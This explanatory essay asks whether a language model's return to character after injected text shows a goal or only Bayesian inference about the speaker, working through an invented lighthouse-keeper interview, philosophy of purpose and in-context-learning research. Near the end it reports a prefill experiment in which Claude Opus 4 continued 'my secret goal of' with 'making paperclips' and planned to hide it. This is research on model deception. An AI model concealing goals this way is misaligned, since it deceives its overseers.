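# Does a language model's return to character after a disturbance show a goal, or only inference from context?

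## What counts as a character recovering, and why does it look like a goal?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the opening of an interview, a story or a chat, it produces a plausible continuation. Most continuations have a speaker, such as a detective in a novel, a caller on a helpline or the polite assistant of a commercial chatbot. The speaker has habits of speech, opinions and often aims. If someone inserts a few words into the speaker's lines that the speaker would never use, the model's later text will often return to the speaker's earlier manner.

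A model's return to character can look like evidence of a goal, because something that returns to its course after being disturbed seems to be aiming at something. But the model may only be inferring from the whole text who is speaking, and a few odd words barely change that inference. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI systems have goals, because resistance to disturbance is an obvious thing to look for.

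### One token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. At each step the network takes in all the tokens so far and computes P(next token | all earlier tokens), a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple program outside the network then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The network runs again on the longer text for each new token. Because of the random draws, the same opening can lead to many different replies.

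An experimenter can stop this loop in the middle of a reply, insert some tokens and restart it. The inserted tokens are called *injected text*. They appear in the speaker's turn without a label, and the network processes them exactly as it would process tokens sampled from its own predictions, though it may still detect that they were improbable at that point. Every later token depends on the injected text as well as on the text before it.

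### The network and the character

The network that computes the probabilities is distinct from the person whose words it is predicting. The pseudonymous writer Janus built the September 2022 essay *Simulators* on this distinction, and the blog Astral Codex Ten explains it by comparison with physics. Physical law determines how events play out, but it would be a stretch to call physics an agent with the goal of making events lawful. On this view, a text predictor determines how texts play out in much the same way. If someone asks it to write as Darth Vader, the threats it produces are Vader's. If it writes that it likes the user, the liking belongs to whichever character is speaking.

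The same post repeats a suggestion by another blogger, Nostalgebraist, that ChatGPT is a predictor playing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because human raters rewarded the underlying model for answers with those qualities. Such an assistant is the *default character* of most chatbots, the one that appears when the context doesn't specify another. A *context-set character* exists only because the current text establishes it. Astral Codex Ten also claims that the network itself has no goals and would not acquire any by getting better at prediction. That claim, which concerned the pure text predictors of 2022, is open to dispute, but the distinction between network and character is useful even to people who reject it.

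Experiments on recovery are much easier to interpret when the character is set by the context, because all the evidence for that character is on the page. A chatbot's return to its assistant's voice may come partly from the context and partly from months of training, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### The lighthouse keeper

Suppose a language model is continuing a 400-token interview with a lighthouse keeper. The interviewer asks long, friendly questions, and the keeper answers each in a few words. He says that the lamp works, the winters are long, and he doesn't get lonely. The interviewer then asks about the view from the gallery. Before the model writes the keeper's answer, an experimenter starts it with "Amazing views, book today", which is five tokens of gushing sales talk, counting the comma. The model then continues the answer.

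The keeper might add "Fog, mostly" and wait for the next question. He might grumble that the tourist board makes him say that. He might talk about sunset packages for another two sentences and stop when the interviewer changes the subject. Or the rest of the interview could turn into an advertisement.

### Measuring the return

*Recovery* means that later text returns to what the character would have written without the injected text. We need to compare against the undisturbed case because characters also change on their own. If the interviewer asks the keeper about his old dog, the keeper may become talkative by token 600 without any disturbance, so talkativeness at that point in the disturbed interview would not be a sign of damage. A single continuation is also a poor guide because the text is sampled randomly.

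The experimenter needs two batches, one of many continuations of the original interview and one of many continuations of the interview with the five tokens added. A reader or a classifier scores both batches, at equal distances from the cut, for how much they sound like the keeper. The character has recovered when the two batches differ no more than two undisturbed batches would. Suppose sales talk turns up in 2 of 100 undisturbed continuations and 60 of 100 disturbed ones during the first 50 tokens, and in 2 and 5 between tokens 150 and 200. The excess has then fallen from 58 continuations to 3.

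Those numbers would show only that the salesman has gone. The speaker could have become the default assistant, who is blandly courteous and also doesn't sell boat trips. To show that the keeper is back, the score has to measure the keeper's own traits.

Biologists have run into a similar problem. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) measured how bacteria swim up a chemical gradient and how a person follows a gradient of heat. They asked how much more often the organism moved toward its target after a disturbance than it would by chance, since even random movement is sometimes in the right direction. They based their measurements on many trajectories rather than judging from one.

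Whether the character returns, how fast it returns and how it returns are best measured separately. The first can be expressed as the share of disturbed continuations that are back in character within a fixed length of text, and the second as the number of tokens until half of the excess has gone. As for the third, the text may ignore the injected words, continue in their style until it fades, or have the character take them back. One model might return to character in 95% of runs, but slowly, as the sales talk fades. Another might return in only 60%, but always with a dry disclaimer in the very next sentence. A single recovery rate would rank the first model higher and leave out the second model's immediate disclaimers, which most people would find more striking.

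The disclaimer also complicates the definition. A keeper who mutters that he doesn't know where *that* came from is fully in character, yet the undisturbed keeper would never have said it. We therefore have to compare their manner of speaking rather than their exact words.

### The case for a goal

The idea that machines can have purposes in a scientific sense goes back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock, though orderly, does not, because its movement isn't directed to any final condition. They held that purpose requires negative feedback, meaning that the remaining distance to the goal controls what the object does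 next. They admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept worth keeping.

Later philosophers tried to make it more precise by looking at patterns of behaviour. In a 1953 book, R. B. Braithwaite took the distinguishing mark to be movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel used two marks, *persistence* and *plasticity*, which Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to that outcome. It is plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. Tugby also quotes the biologist E. S. Russell, who in 1945 named "the use of alternative means towards the same end" among the hallmarks of directed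 activity.

The keeper appears to do well by these standards. He returns to character after sales talk, and he might also do so after a line of pirate slang or a burst of legal boilerplate. He returns whether the injection falls early or late in an answer, and he does it in several ways, such as simply changing the subject or grumbling about the tourist board. If a falcon pursued a mouse this way, we would readily say that catching the mouse was its goal.

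### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also shows persistence and plasticity. It rolls back to the bottom when pushed up the side in any direction, and it ends up there from any starting point on the rim. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau treats the marble as a standard counterexample, along with a pendulum repeatedly disturbed by gusts of wind. Hobbes had a similar worry. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, quotes him mocking the scholastic account of falling bodies, "as if stones and metals had a desire". Nagel conceded the point. Nearly any process that restores an equilibrium is persistent and plastic, so a concept of goal-directedness based on these two properties alone would be too broad to be useful.

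Nagel tried to solve this problem by adding conditions about how the system works inside, but much of Bedau's paper describes systems that meet such conditions and still have no goal. A pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets the condition of having at least two independent variables, and putting a magnet under a steel bob gives a pendulum two independent restoring forces. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the system's own organisation and not merely from laws of nature, as when a governor holds a steam engine's speed steady only while it is connected. Bedau answers that the marble's return depends on organisation as well, since it stops if somebody smashes the bowl. Bedau also describes a pendulum whose rubber band changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, to show that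 a system can have a complex and indirect causal link from disturbance to correction without having a goal.

The last reply, which appeals to complexity, matters most for language models. A network with billions of parameters links the injected words to the keeper's next sentence by a complex and indirect route, but it produces everything else it writes that way too, so complexity cannot show which behaviour is directed at a goal. Bedau himself proposes that such behaviour must be of value to something. A chatbot's steady manner may meet that condition by serving its users, but the goal would then belong to the users, just as it belongs to a surveyor who uses a marble and bowl as a level.

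The marble returns to an *attractor*, a state or pattern to which a process returns from nearby states because of its dynamics, whether or not it has a goal. Some philosophers use attractors to define goals. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors in an organism's activity, but they also require more than a return: the organism must start an action in relation to the goal, adjust it along the way and end it in a meaningful manner.

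Feedback looks like a better way to exclude the marble, but Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished feedback in the broad sense, where output returns as input, from control by error, which is the kind they meant. Text generation has feedback in the broad sense, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. That loop could just as well move the text further from the keeper, with each gushing phrase making another more likely. To find purpose in Rosenblueth's sense, one would have to show that something in the network tracks how far the text has strayed from the keeper and uses that distance to steer it back.

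Even then, the goal would be hard to name. Tugby recalls Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouch fits a goal of catching a mouse, but also one of catching a bird. The keeper's return to character likewise fits goals of staying terse, finishing the interview or writing probable text. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that conclusion goes too far, we can learn little about a goal from the return alone.

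### The explanation without a goal

The rival explanation, the *inference account*, combines Janus's picture of the model as a simulator of characters with the Bayesian view of in-context learning, on which a model treats the text so far as evidence about what kind of text it is in. Four hundred tokens of short answers are strong evidence for a terse keeper, and five tokens of sales talk are much weaker evidence against him, so he remains by far the most likely speaker and the model keeps predicting his words. On this account, nothing monitors the character or corrects deviations. Tugby's definition of persistence requires compensating changes, but here there is little to compensate for, because the model's estimate of who was speaking hardly changed even though the text was briefly out of character. Bayes' rule determines how much five tokens should change that estimate.

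## Why would a predictor ignore a few out-of-character words?

Suppose the answers in the lighthouse interview could come from only two characters, the keeper (A) or a boat-trip salesman (B). Before the interview starts, each has a *prior* probability, which reflects how often such a speaker turns up in text of this kind. The *likelihood* of the text under each character, P(text | A) or P(text | B), is the probability that he would produce the words on the page. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the two products so that they add up to one. The results are the characters' *posterior* probabilities, given all the text so far.

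A model that doesn't know who is speaking does best to average over the candidates when it predicts the next token:

P(next token | text) = P(A | text) × P(next token | text, A) + P(B | text) × P(next token | text, B)

Statisticians call this weighted average the *posterior predictive distribution*. When the posterior probability of the keeper is close to one, the salesman contributes almost nothing to the average, so the model writes what the keeper would say without a separate rule about staying in character.

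### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule is easier to use with ratios, because the rescaling cancels:

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(text | A) / P(text | B)]

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

log odds of A over B = prior log odds + sum over all tokens of log [P(token | earlier tokens, A) / P(token | earlier tokens, B)]

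Each token adds a number to a running total. The number is positive if the keeper was more likely to produce that token, negative if the salesman was, and zero if both were equally likely to. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum to describe how a language model takes on a persona from examples in its prompt. In the paper's fitted formula, however, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples.

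Most tokens reveal very little about the speaker, since keepers and salesmen both use words like "the" and "of". Suppose the tokens of the interview, including the questions, favour the keeper by an average of 0.05 nats each, so a typical token is about 5% more probable if he is the speaker. If the prior odds are even, 400 such tokens bring the log odds to +20, or about 485 million to 1 in his favour.

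Now the experimenter inserts "Amazing views, book today". Suppose each of its five tokens contributes −2 nats, meaning that it is about seven times as probable from the salesman as from the keeper. Together they lower the log odds from 20 to 10, which still favors the keeper by about 22,000 to 1. The keeper is still favored because the context has 80 times as many tokens as the injected text, while each injected token shifts the log odds only 40 times as much as a context token.

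"Ignore" is therefore not quite the right word for what the predictor does. The injection has cancelled half of the evidence for the keeper. The loss hardly shows in the next prediction, because a probability so close to one has almost no room to change. Further sales talk makes it visible:

| Injected tokens | Log odds for the keeper | Probability of the keeper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | 99.9999998% |
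| 5 | +10 | 99.995% |
| 8 | +4 | 98% |
| 9 | +2 | 88% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 11 | −2 | 12% |
| 12 | −4 | 2% |

The break-even injection is ten tokens, and the whole shift from keeper to salesman happens within a few tokens of that length. If the interview had run to 800 tokens, it would have supplied 40 nats of evidence for the keeper, and the break-even point would have been twenty tokens. The prior matters less. If keepers were a thousand times more common than salesmen in interviews like this one, that would add about 7 nats, enough to offset three or four more injected tokens.

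This sum depends on how the two characters compare, not on how strange the words are. If the experimenter typed a string of random letters, the log odds would hardly move, because both men would be about equally unlikely to write it. This may be why models also recover from damage unrelated to character. Shuffled words, for example, are bad writing from any speaker, so they don't favour a rival character. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, could recover as it wrote on after researchers shuffled the words in its opening text.

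### Why training would lead to the same predictions

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training should lead a language model to the results of Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule in. At each position in the training text, the network's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies with which tokens follow each context. If the training text comes from many sources and each document keeps to one of them, those frequencies are exactly the weighted average given above. A network that reaches the minimum therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner, whatever its architecture or internal workings.

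One of their toy corpora has two unconnected parts, one about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka. To predict well, a network has to infer from the early words which part the text comes from, although it isn't directly trained to do so.

The argument applies only to text that resembles the training data. Rare text contributes little to the average penalty, so a network can come very close to the minimum penalty and still predict poorly when, for example, an interview breaks off for an advertisement. The argument also leaves open whether the network would infer the right source from text unlike anything in its corpus.

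### Inference from unnatural text

The prompts people give language models are often unnatural text. A typical prompt might be "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which the model is supposed to complete with "Polish". In real biographies, a nationality usually comes before an occupation, not another person's name. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked how a model can infer what such a prompt is about when the transitions between its examples are so improbable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, credit them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

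In their idealised corpus, every document starts with a random draw of a *concept*, θ. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits tokens. The concept stays the same throughout a document, while the hidden state changes at every step. Biography could be one concept, and in the lighthouse interview the concept would be the keeper.

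A prompt consists of n examples, all generated from one concept θ* and separated by a delimiter such as a line break. For any rival concept θ, Xie and colleagues define r as the average log-likelihood ratio of θ against θ* per example. The rival's weight in the model's prediction is then proportional to its prior times exp(n × r). If r converges to a negative number for every rival, the rivals' weights approach zero as n grows, and θ* alone determines the prediction.

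The joins could prevent this, since an unnatural transition may happen to be less unnatural under the wrong concept. The *distinguishability condition* rules that out. For examples of k tokens it requires, for every rival θ,

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

Each term on the left is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of nats by which a token in that position favours θ* over θ. The 0.05 nats per token in the keeper's interview is the same kind of quantity. The terms on the right are upper limits on how far a join can favour the rival. The limit ε(start) equals log(1/c), where c is the lowest probability that any hidden state has of starting a document, and ε(delimiter) shrinks towards zero as delimiters become equally common under all concepts. Suppose c is 1 in 100 and delimiters are equally common under all concepts. The joins can then favour the rival by at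 most 4.6 nats per example, and examples with half a nat of evidence per token need at least ten tokens to outweigh that.

If the condition holds, along with some assumptions about the corpus, the model's most probable answer converges to the right one as the number of examples grows. If a rival is too close to θ* to satisfy the condition, it makes similar predictions, and Xie and colleagues show that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. This result is less reassuring for characters, because a keeper and a smuggler posing as one may give the same answers for 400 tokens and very different ones when the police arrive.

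Every example in these prompts introduces new errors, so each example must also supply enough evidence to outweigh them. The lighthouse interview has only one interruption, which provides a fixed amount of evidence against the keeper. Any steady evidence for him will exceed that amount if the context is long enough. If an experimenter kept repeating the five-token injection, the interview would resemble the prompts of Xie and colleagues. Each repetition would add 10 nats of evidence against the keeper, so the character would persist only if more than 200 tokens of in-character text separated one injection from the next.

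### The GINC experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset generated from a mixture of five concepts, with 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With the smallest vocabulary and the longest prompts, a 4-layer transformer got 60% right, a 16-layer transformer 85% and an LSTM 96%.

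When the training corpus had only one concept, further examples didn't help, presumably because there was nothing to infer. Training on random transitions, which exposed the network to every possible pair of tokens, didn't work either. In another variant with more predictable text, a few examples made the answers worse than no examples, and accuracy recovered as more examples followed. Xie and colleagues suggest that the odd structure of the prompt was distracting at first. This looks much like a disturbance and a recovery, though the network was trained only to predict strings of meaningless letters.

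A smaller experiment of theirs bears on the claim that a context twice as long withstands twice the injection. On a passage-completion task, GPT-3 scored 69.8% with five short examples in its prompt and 71.4% with ten. When the ten were the same five shown twice, it scored 69.6%. The differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect from summing log-likelihood ratios. The second copy of a text is easy to predict from the first whoever the speaker is, so it adds almost nothing to the log odds. An interview with the keeper that is twice as long would therefore withstand twice the injection only if he says something new in the added part.

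### Which assumptions hold for injected text?

The theorem assumes that no hidden state or token is impossible under the true concept. Without this assumption, a single impossible word would rule out the keeper however long he had been talking, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The assumption seems mild for natural text. Real transcripts contain misprints, jokes and quotations, so a predictor trained on them should give even the tersest speaker some small chance of saying almost anything. But that chance can be very small. The worked example uses a moderate figure of −2 nats per token, and one word at −20 would have cancelled all 400 tokens of context.

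It also assumes that the concept stays the same throughout the document. The lighthouse calculation makes the same assumption, since it treats the speaker as either always the keeper or always the salesman. But speakers change in real texts, and a reader might take the sales talk as a sign that someone else has started talking. The odds that the keeper is still speaking can then be much lower than 22,000 to 1.

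The true concept must also be among those in the training corpus. In GINC, the network failed on prompts from unseen concepts. This would be a serious problem for a keeper the experimenter has just invented, but the network may have failed because it had only five concepts to learn from. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on mixtures of simple random processes. Networks trained on only a few processes treated every new sequence as a blend of them, while networks trained on many also learned to predict a new process from the statistics of the sequence itself. Large language models are trained on text about a huge variety of people, so they can probably predict an unfamiliar keeper too.

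The least safe assumption is that the network fits its training distribution perfectly. Injected text is deliberately improbable, and training constrains the network least on improbable text. How well a network predicts ordinary text doesn't determine how it will handle injected text. For example, the 12-layer and 16-layer GINC transformers had the same validation loss on ordinary documents, 1.33, but scored 81% and 85% on the prompts.

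The theorem also differs from the injection experiment in a way that isn't among the listed assumptions. In the theorem, all the examples come from the true concept and only the joins between them are unnatural, whereas an experimenter chooses injected words because the character wouldn't say them. The limits on the right-hand side of the distinguishability condition don't cover such words. The sum of log-likelihood ratios still applies, but the experimenter has to estimate its terms for each character and each injection.

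### The keeper and the state of the conversation

A reader of an interview infers who is speaking and the *local state* of the conversation: what the speaker is talking about, whether he is in the middle of a sentence, and whether he has just said something odd. In the model of Xie and colleagues, the speaker corresponds to the fixed concept and the local state to the moving hidden state. Xie and colleagues note that a language model has to infer both to do well on their task. Its prediction then averages over characters and, for each character, over the states he might be in.

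Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found signs that real language models keep track of local states. They gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study and the models were unlikely to have seen. A simple linear readout of the models' internal activations recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden states, with R² (the share of variance explained) peaking between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing this part of the activations with the values for an unrelated state made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using it. An interview is far messier than these sequences, which contained only two or three different letters and came from processes that the researchers had selected because the models predicted them well.

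The small transformers of Yan and colleagues show the separation more directly. At most layers, their internal state was close to a sum of one part for the process that generated the sequence and another for the current token. The weights on the possible processes closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding weight on a persona rose from one third to 0.95 as the number of that persona's statements in the prompt rose from 0 to 128, although nobody knows the exact posterior there. The separation weakened in the late layers for two of the kinds of process, and it failed for sequences of matching brackets, where each closing bracket depends on an opening one that may be far back. A digression that a speaker has to finish before returning to his subject may resemble these bracket sequences more than it resembles rolls of dice.

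If the separation holds even roughly, an injection can change the local state without changing the character. After "Amazing views, book today", the speaker is still almost certainly the keeper, but he has just delivered a line of advertising, and a good predictor has to continue from there. He may finish the pitch, because people who start a slogan usually complete it. He may apologise, or explain that the tourist board makes him say it, since people who hear themselves say something absurd often comment on it. In each case the same character continues from an unusual state, which doesn't require a goal of returning to character.

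In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock motive of rogue AIs in fiction, and planned to keep quiet about it. It then gave a friendly, harmless visible answer. That answer doesn't settle which character was speaking. The usual assistant may have returned after the inserted words disturbed the local state for a paragraph, but an assistant with a secret love of paperclips would have given the same harmless answer, as the model noted in its reasoning.

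The local state also explains why a return can be slow even when the model gives little probability to any other speaker. If the keeper has a 0.3 chance of leaving the subject of boat trips after each sentence, 34% of runs (0.7³) will still be on it after three sentences, and 12% (0.7⁶) after six. Averaged over a hundred runs, the sales talk fades smoothly, which can look like a gradual pull back to character, but in each run it stops at a single point. A slow recovery therefore doesn't show that the model was giving more probability to another speaker.

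Local states also change how much an injection counts against the keeper. The worked example counted 2 nats against him for every token, but a keeper who has somehow begun to recite an advertisement will probably go on reciting it, so the later words are weaker evidence against him. If the first token counts for 6 nats and each later one for half a nat, the five-token injection totals 8 nats and the break-even length rises from 10 tokens to 29. If five single words of sales talk appeared in five different answers, each would need a new lapse at 6 nats, and the total of 30 would be more than the original 400 tokens could outweigh. These figures are invented, but an experimenter could check the pattern by comparing the effect of the same number of words injected in one block and scattered through the interview.

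This account allows the keeper to apologise, explain himself, change the subject or carry on for six sentences, so it can fit almost any manner of return after the fact. Testing it requires knowing beforehand how the character behaves after an odd remark. One way to find out is to collect runs in which the keeper strays into sales talk without any injection, and to measure how long he stays there and how often he comments on it. If the network treats injected words like any others, he should return from an injected digression at the same speed and in the same manner.

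## What changes if the character can change or the words may be someone else's?

The lighthouse calculation assumed that one man gives all the answers and that every word in them is his own. In ordinary text, though, the speaker can change, an interview can include a quotation from a brochure, and an advertisement can interrupt an article. A predictor that has learned this from its training text should treat "Amazing views, book today" differently from one that hasn't. It could still return to the keeper by inference alone, but after different injections and at a different speed. So the inference account covers several models, which make different predictions about the same experiment.

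### A speaker who can be replaced

Suppose that before every token there is a 0.001 chance that the speaker changes, from keeper to salesman or back. Statisticians call the chance of a change at each step the *hazard rate*, H. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the exact rule for updating the log odds in this situation. Before the next token arrives, the current log odds L shrink to

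ψ(L) = L + log[(1 − H)/H + exp(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + exp(L)]

and the evidence from the new token then adds to them as before. If H is zero, nothing shrinks, and we are back to the plain sum that gave the keeper 20 nats. If L is large, ψ(L) approaches log[(1 − H)/H], which is log 999, or about 6.9 nats, when H is 0.001. This is a ceiling on the evidence that the predictor can carry from one token to the next. Even if the keeper certainly wrote the last word, there is one chance in a thousand that someone else writes the next.

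The interview doesn't get near the ceiling, because its evidence comes in slowly. Each ordinary token cuts the salesman's probability by about 5%, while the possible change of speaker adds about 0.001 to it. The two effects balance when his probability is about 0.02. The odds are then 51 to 1 in the keeper's favour, or 3.9 nats. The log odds reach 3.7 after 100 tokens and 3.9 after 150, and the other 250 tokens of the interview add almost nothing. (Real tokens vary in how much they reveal, so the log odds would wander around this level.)

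When the speaker can change, two injected tokens, "Amazing views", bring the two characters about level, with the keeper at 47%. A 4,000-token interview would leave the keeper's probability no higher than a 400-token one would. After all five tokens, the salesman leads by about 400 to 1, whereas the keeper still led by 22,000 to 1 after the same words when the speaker couldn't change.

The keeper can still come back. It would take about 76 tokens of ordinary interview text after the slogan to make the two men equally likely again. But the model is now mostly writing the salesman's lines, so the evidence for the keeper would have to come from the interviewer, who may keep asking about the lamp.

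In this variant, the effect of a disturbance also wears off. After an injection and 300 ordinary tokens, the log odds are back at 3.9, as in an undisturbed interview. With a fixed speaker, the loss of 10 nats is permanent. However, simulations by Glaze and colleagues show that evidence against the current belief takes longer to wear off than equally strong evidence for it. In the interview, five tokens of emphatically keeper-like talk, at +2 nats each, would raise the log odds to 8.8, and 50 ordinary tokens would then bring them down to 4.0. Fifty ordinary tokens after the slogan would leave the log odds at −1.4, still favoring the salesman.

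These results depend on the hazard rate, H. At one change in 100,000 tokens, the log odds would settle near 8.5, and four or five injected tokens would overturn them. The rate probably also varies within a text. If there were a 5% chance that the speaker changes at the start of an answer, the predictor could carry only 2.9 nats across that point, and fewer than two injected tokens would make the characters equally likely. The same words would have much less effect in mid-sentence, where speakers rarely change. An experimenter could estimate H by fitting it to a model's predictions. Glaze and colleagues did much the same with people who had to guess which of two triangles on a screen had produced a star. Their subjects adapted, imperfectly, to hazard rates between 0.05 and 0.95.

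A more extreme model gives the old speaker no extra chance of returning after a change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) treats a sequence as a series of runs, each with parameters drawn independently of the previous run's. Its algorithm keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the time since the last change. For each run length, it predicts the next item using only the data since that change, then averages the predictions. Adams and MacKay tested it on measurements from drilling a well, with an average run of 250 readings. The changes it inferred corresponded well to abrupt shifts in the data, and its predictions became less certain just after each one.

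In an interview of this kind, a change of speaker would make the keeper's earlier answers irrelevant, and the next speaker could be anyone. The language model would return to the keeper mainly when it assigned a low probability to a change of speaker. Its text should also be more varied just after the injection, as the drilling predictions were. Real interviews are probably closer to the two-speaker model, because people who are interrupted usually resume.

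The architecture of current networks can support such inferences. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) proves that a transformer can approximate the Bayesian prediction for data that switch from one linear rule to another at an unknown point. The proof constructs suitable weights but doesn't show that training on ordinary text would produce them.

### Words from another source

The speaker may also stay the same while some of the words in his turn come from elsewhere. He may be reading out a brochure, or a web page may have lost the line break before an advertisement. Suppose any span of text has a 1% chance of coming from such a *foreign source*, and that foreign text resembles the salesman's. If the keeper is the speaker, the probability of the span is

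P(span | keeper) = 0.99 × P(span | keeper's own words) + 0.01 × P(span | foreign source)

The five injected tokens are 22,000 times less probable as the keeper's own words than as the salesman's, so the first term is tiny. The second term is only 100 times smaller than the probability of the same words from the salesman. The injection therefore reduces the keeper's lead by about log 100, or 4.6 nats, instead of 10, and leaves him 15.4 nats ahead. More outrageous sales talk would shrink the first term further but not the second, so no single span can reduce his lead by more than 4.6 nats.

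The same formula gives the probability that the keeper didn't write the words:

| Injected tokens | Cost to the keeper (nats) | Probability that the words are foreign, if the keeper is the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 80% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 97% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 99.6% |

After five tokens, someone else has almost certainly inserted words into the keeper's speech, and a good predictor has to continue from there. People in that situation sometimes say "That wasn't me", so the model will sometimes write it. This disavowal requires neither a goal nor any record of which tokens the network generated, even though it looks like self-monitoring. If only one speaker in ten comments on stray words in the training text, the model should disavow the slogan in only about 10% of runs and say nothing about it in the rest. Experiments would have to measure the rate in real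 models.

Disavowal also requires an established character. After only 20 tokens of interview, the probability that the keeper is speaking and the slogan is someone else's would be 3%, because the speaker could easily be the salesman. It would rise to 60% after 100 tokens and 99% after 200.

The limit of 4.6 nats is the most fragile part of this calculation, because it assumes the foreign source matches the injected words well. A source broad enough to include every brochure, misprint and song lyric gives any particular slogan very little probability. If the slogan were 55 times less probable from the foreign source than from the salesman, the keeper would lose 8.4 nats, and the probability that the slogan was foreign would drop to 80%. Length also matters a little, because quotations end. If each token of a foreign span had a 10% chance of being its last, the keeper would lose about 0.1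 nats with every further token. That is still far less than 2, and the break-even injection would be about 150 tokens long instead of ten. Such a model might also continue the advertisement for a while before returning to the keeper, because the quotation may not be over.

Statisticians call this the problem of outliers, observations that disagree sharply with the rest of the data. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on it. When sources of information conflict, models based on normal distributions typically produce a compromise that may agree with neither source. Models based on *heavy-tailed* distributions, which give extreme values more probability, typically favour one source and reject the other wholly or partly as the conflict grows.

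In the interview, a compromise would be a third character, a keeper who sells boat trips on the side. Suppose he is a thousand times rarer than the ordinary keeper, gives the same answers as the ordinary keeper over the first 400 tokens, and is as likely as the salesman to produce the slogan. He starts 6.9 nats behind the ordinary keeper, and the long context doesn't widen the gap. The injection then gains him 10 nats, which makes him 22 times as probable as the ordinary keeper. If the model allows for foreign text, he gains only 4.6 nats, and the ordinary keeper stays ahead by 10 to 1. So whether the model allows for foreign text can decide whether it returns to the original character or to a slightly altered one.

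The formula for the keeper's span is a version of the *contamination model*. *Posterior Robustness with Milder Conditions* (Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa, 2023) studies this model for regression, which fits a line to points, a few of which may be outliers. In its version, the distribution of outliers does not depend on the line. Under certain conditions, an outlier's influence on the fit then falls to zero as it moves ever further from the other points. The slogan keeps some influence because the salesman can explain it without a foreign source. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) uses the term *partial robustness* for cases like the slogan's, where outliers keep a significant but limited influence however extreme they become.

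Inference can also fail to reject an outlier. Hamura and colleagues fitted a line to five points and moved one of them from 0.1 to 100 units above its true position. The 95% interval for the line at one position widened from 1.56 to 2.39 under a prior that made very noisy data unlikely, but from 2.27 to 82.8 under a prior that left more room for noise, because the outlier then counted as evidence that all the data were noisy. By analogy, if a model assigns enough probability to erratic speakers, one slogan might count as evidence that the speaker is erratic and make everything the model had inferred about him uncertain.

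### The predictor's own words

Everything the model writes after the injection counts as further evidence of who is speaking. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a puzzle about two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, to show what can go wrong. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box he opens. If the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty when the true chance is one half.

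The error lies in *conditioning* on the action, which means using it as evidence about whatever normally causes it. The model should treat its choice as an *intervention*, written do(a), which has effects but reveals nothing about hidden causes:

P(prize in box 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

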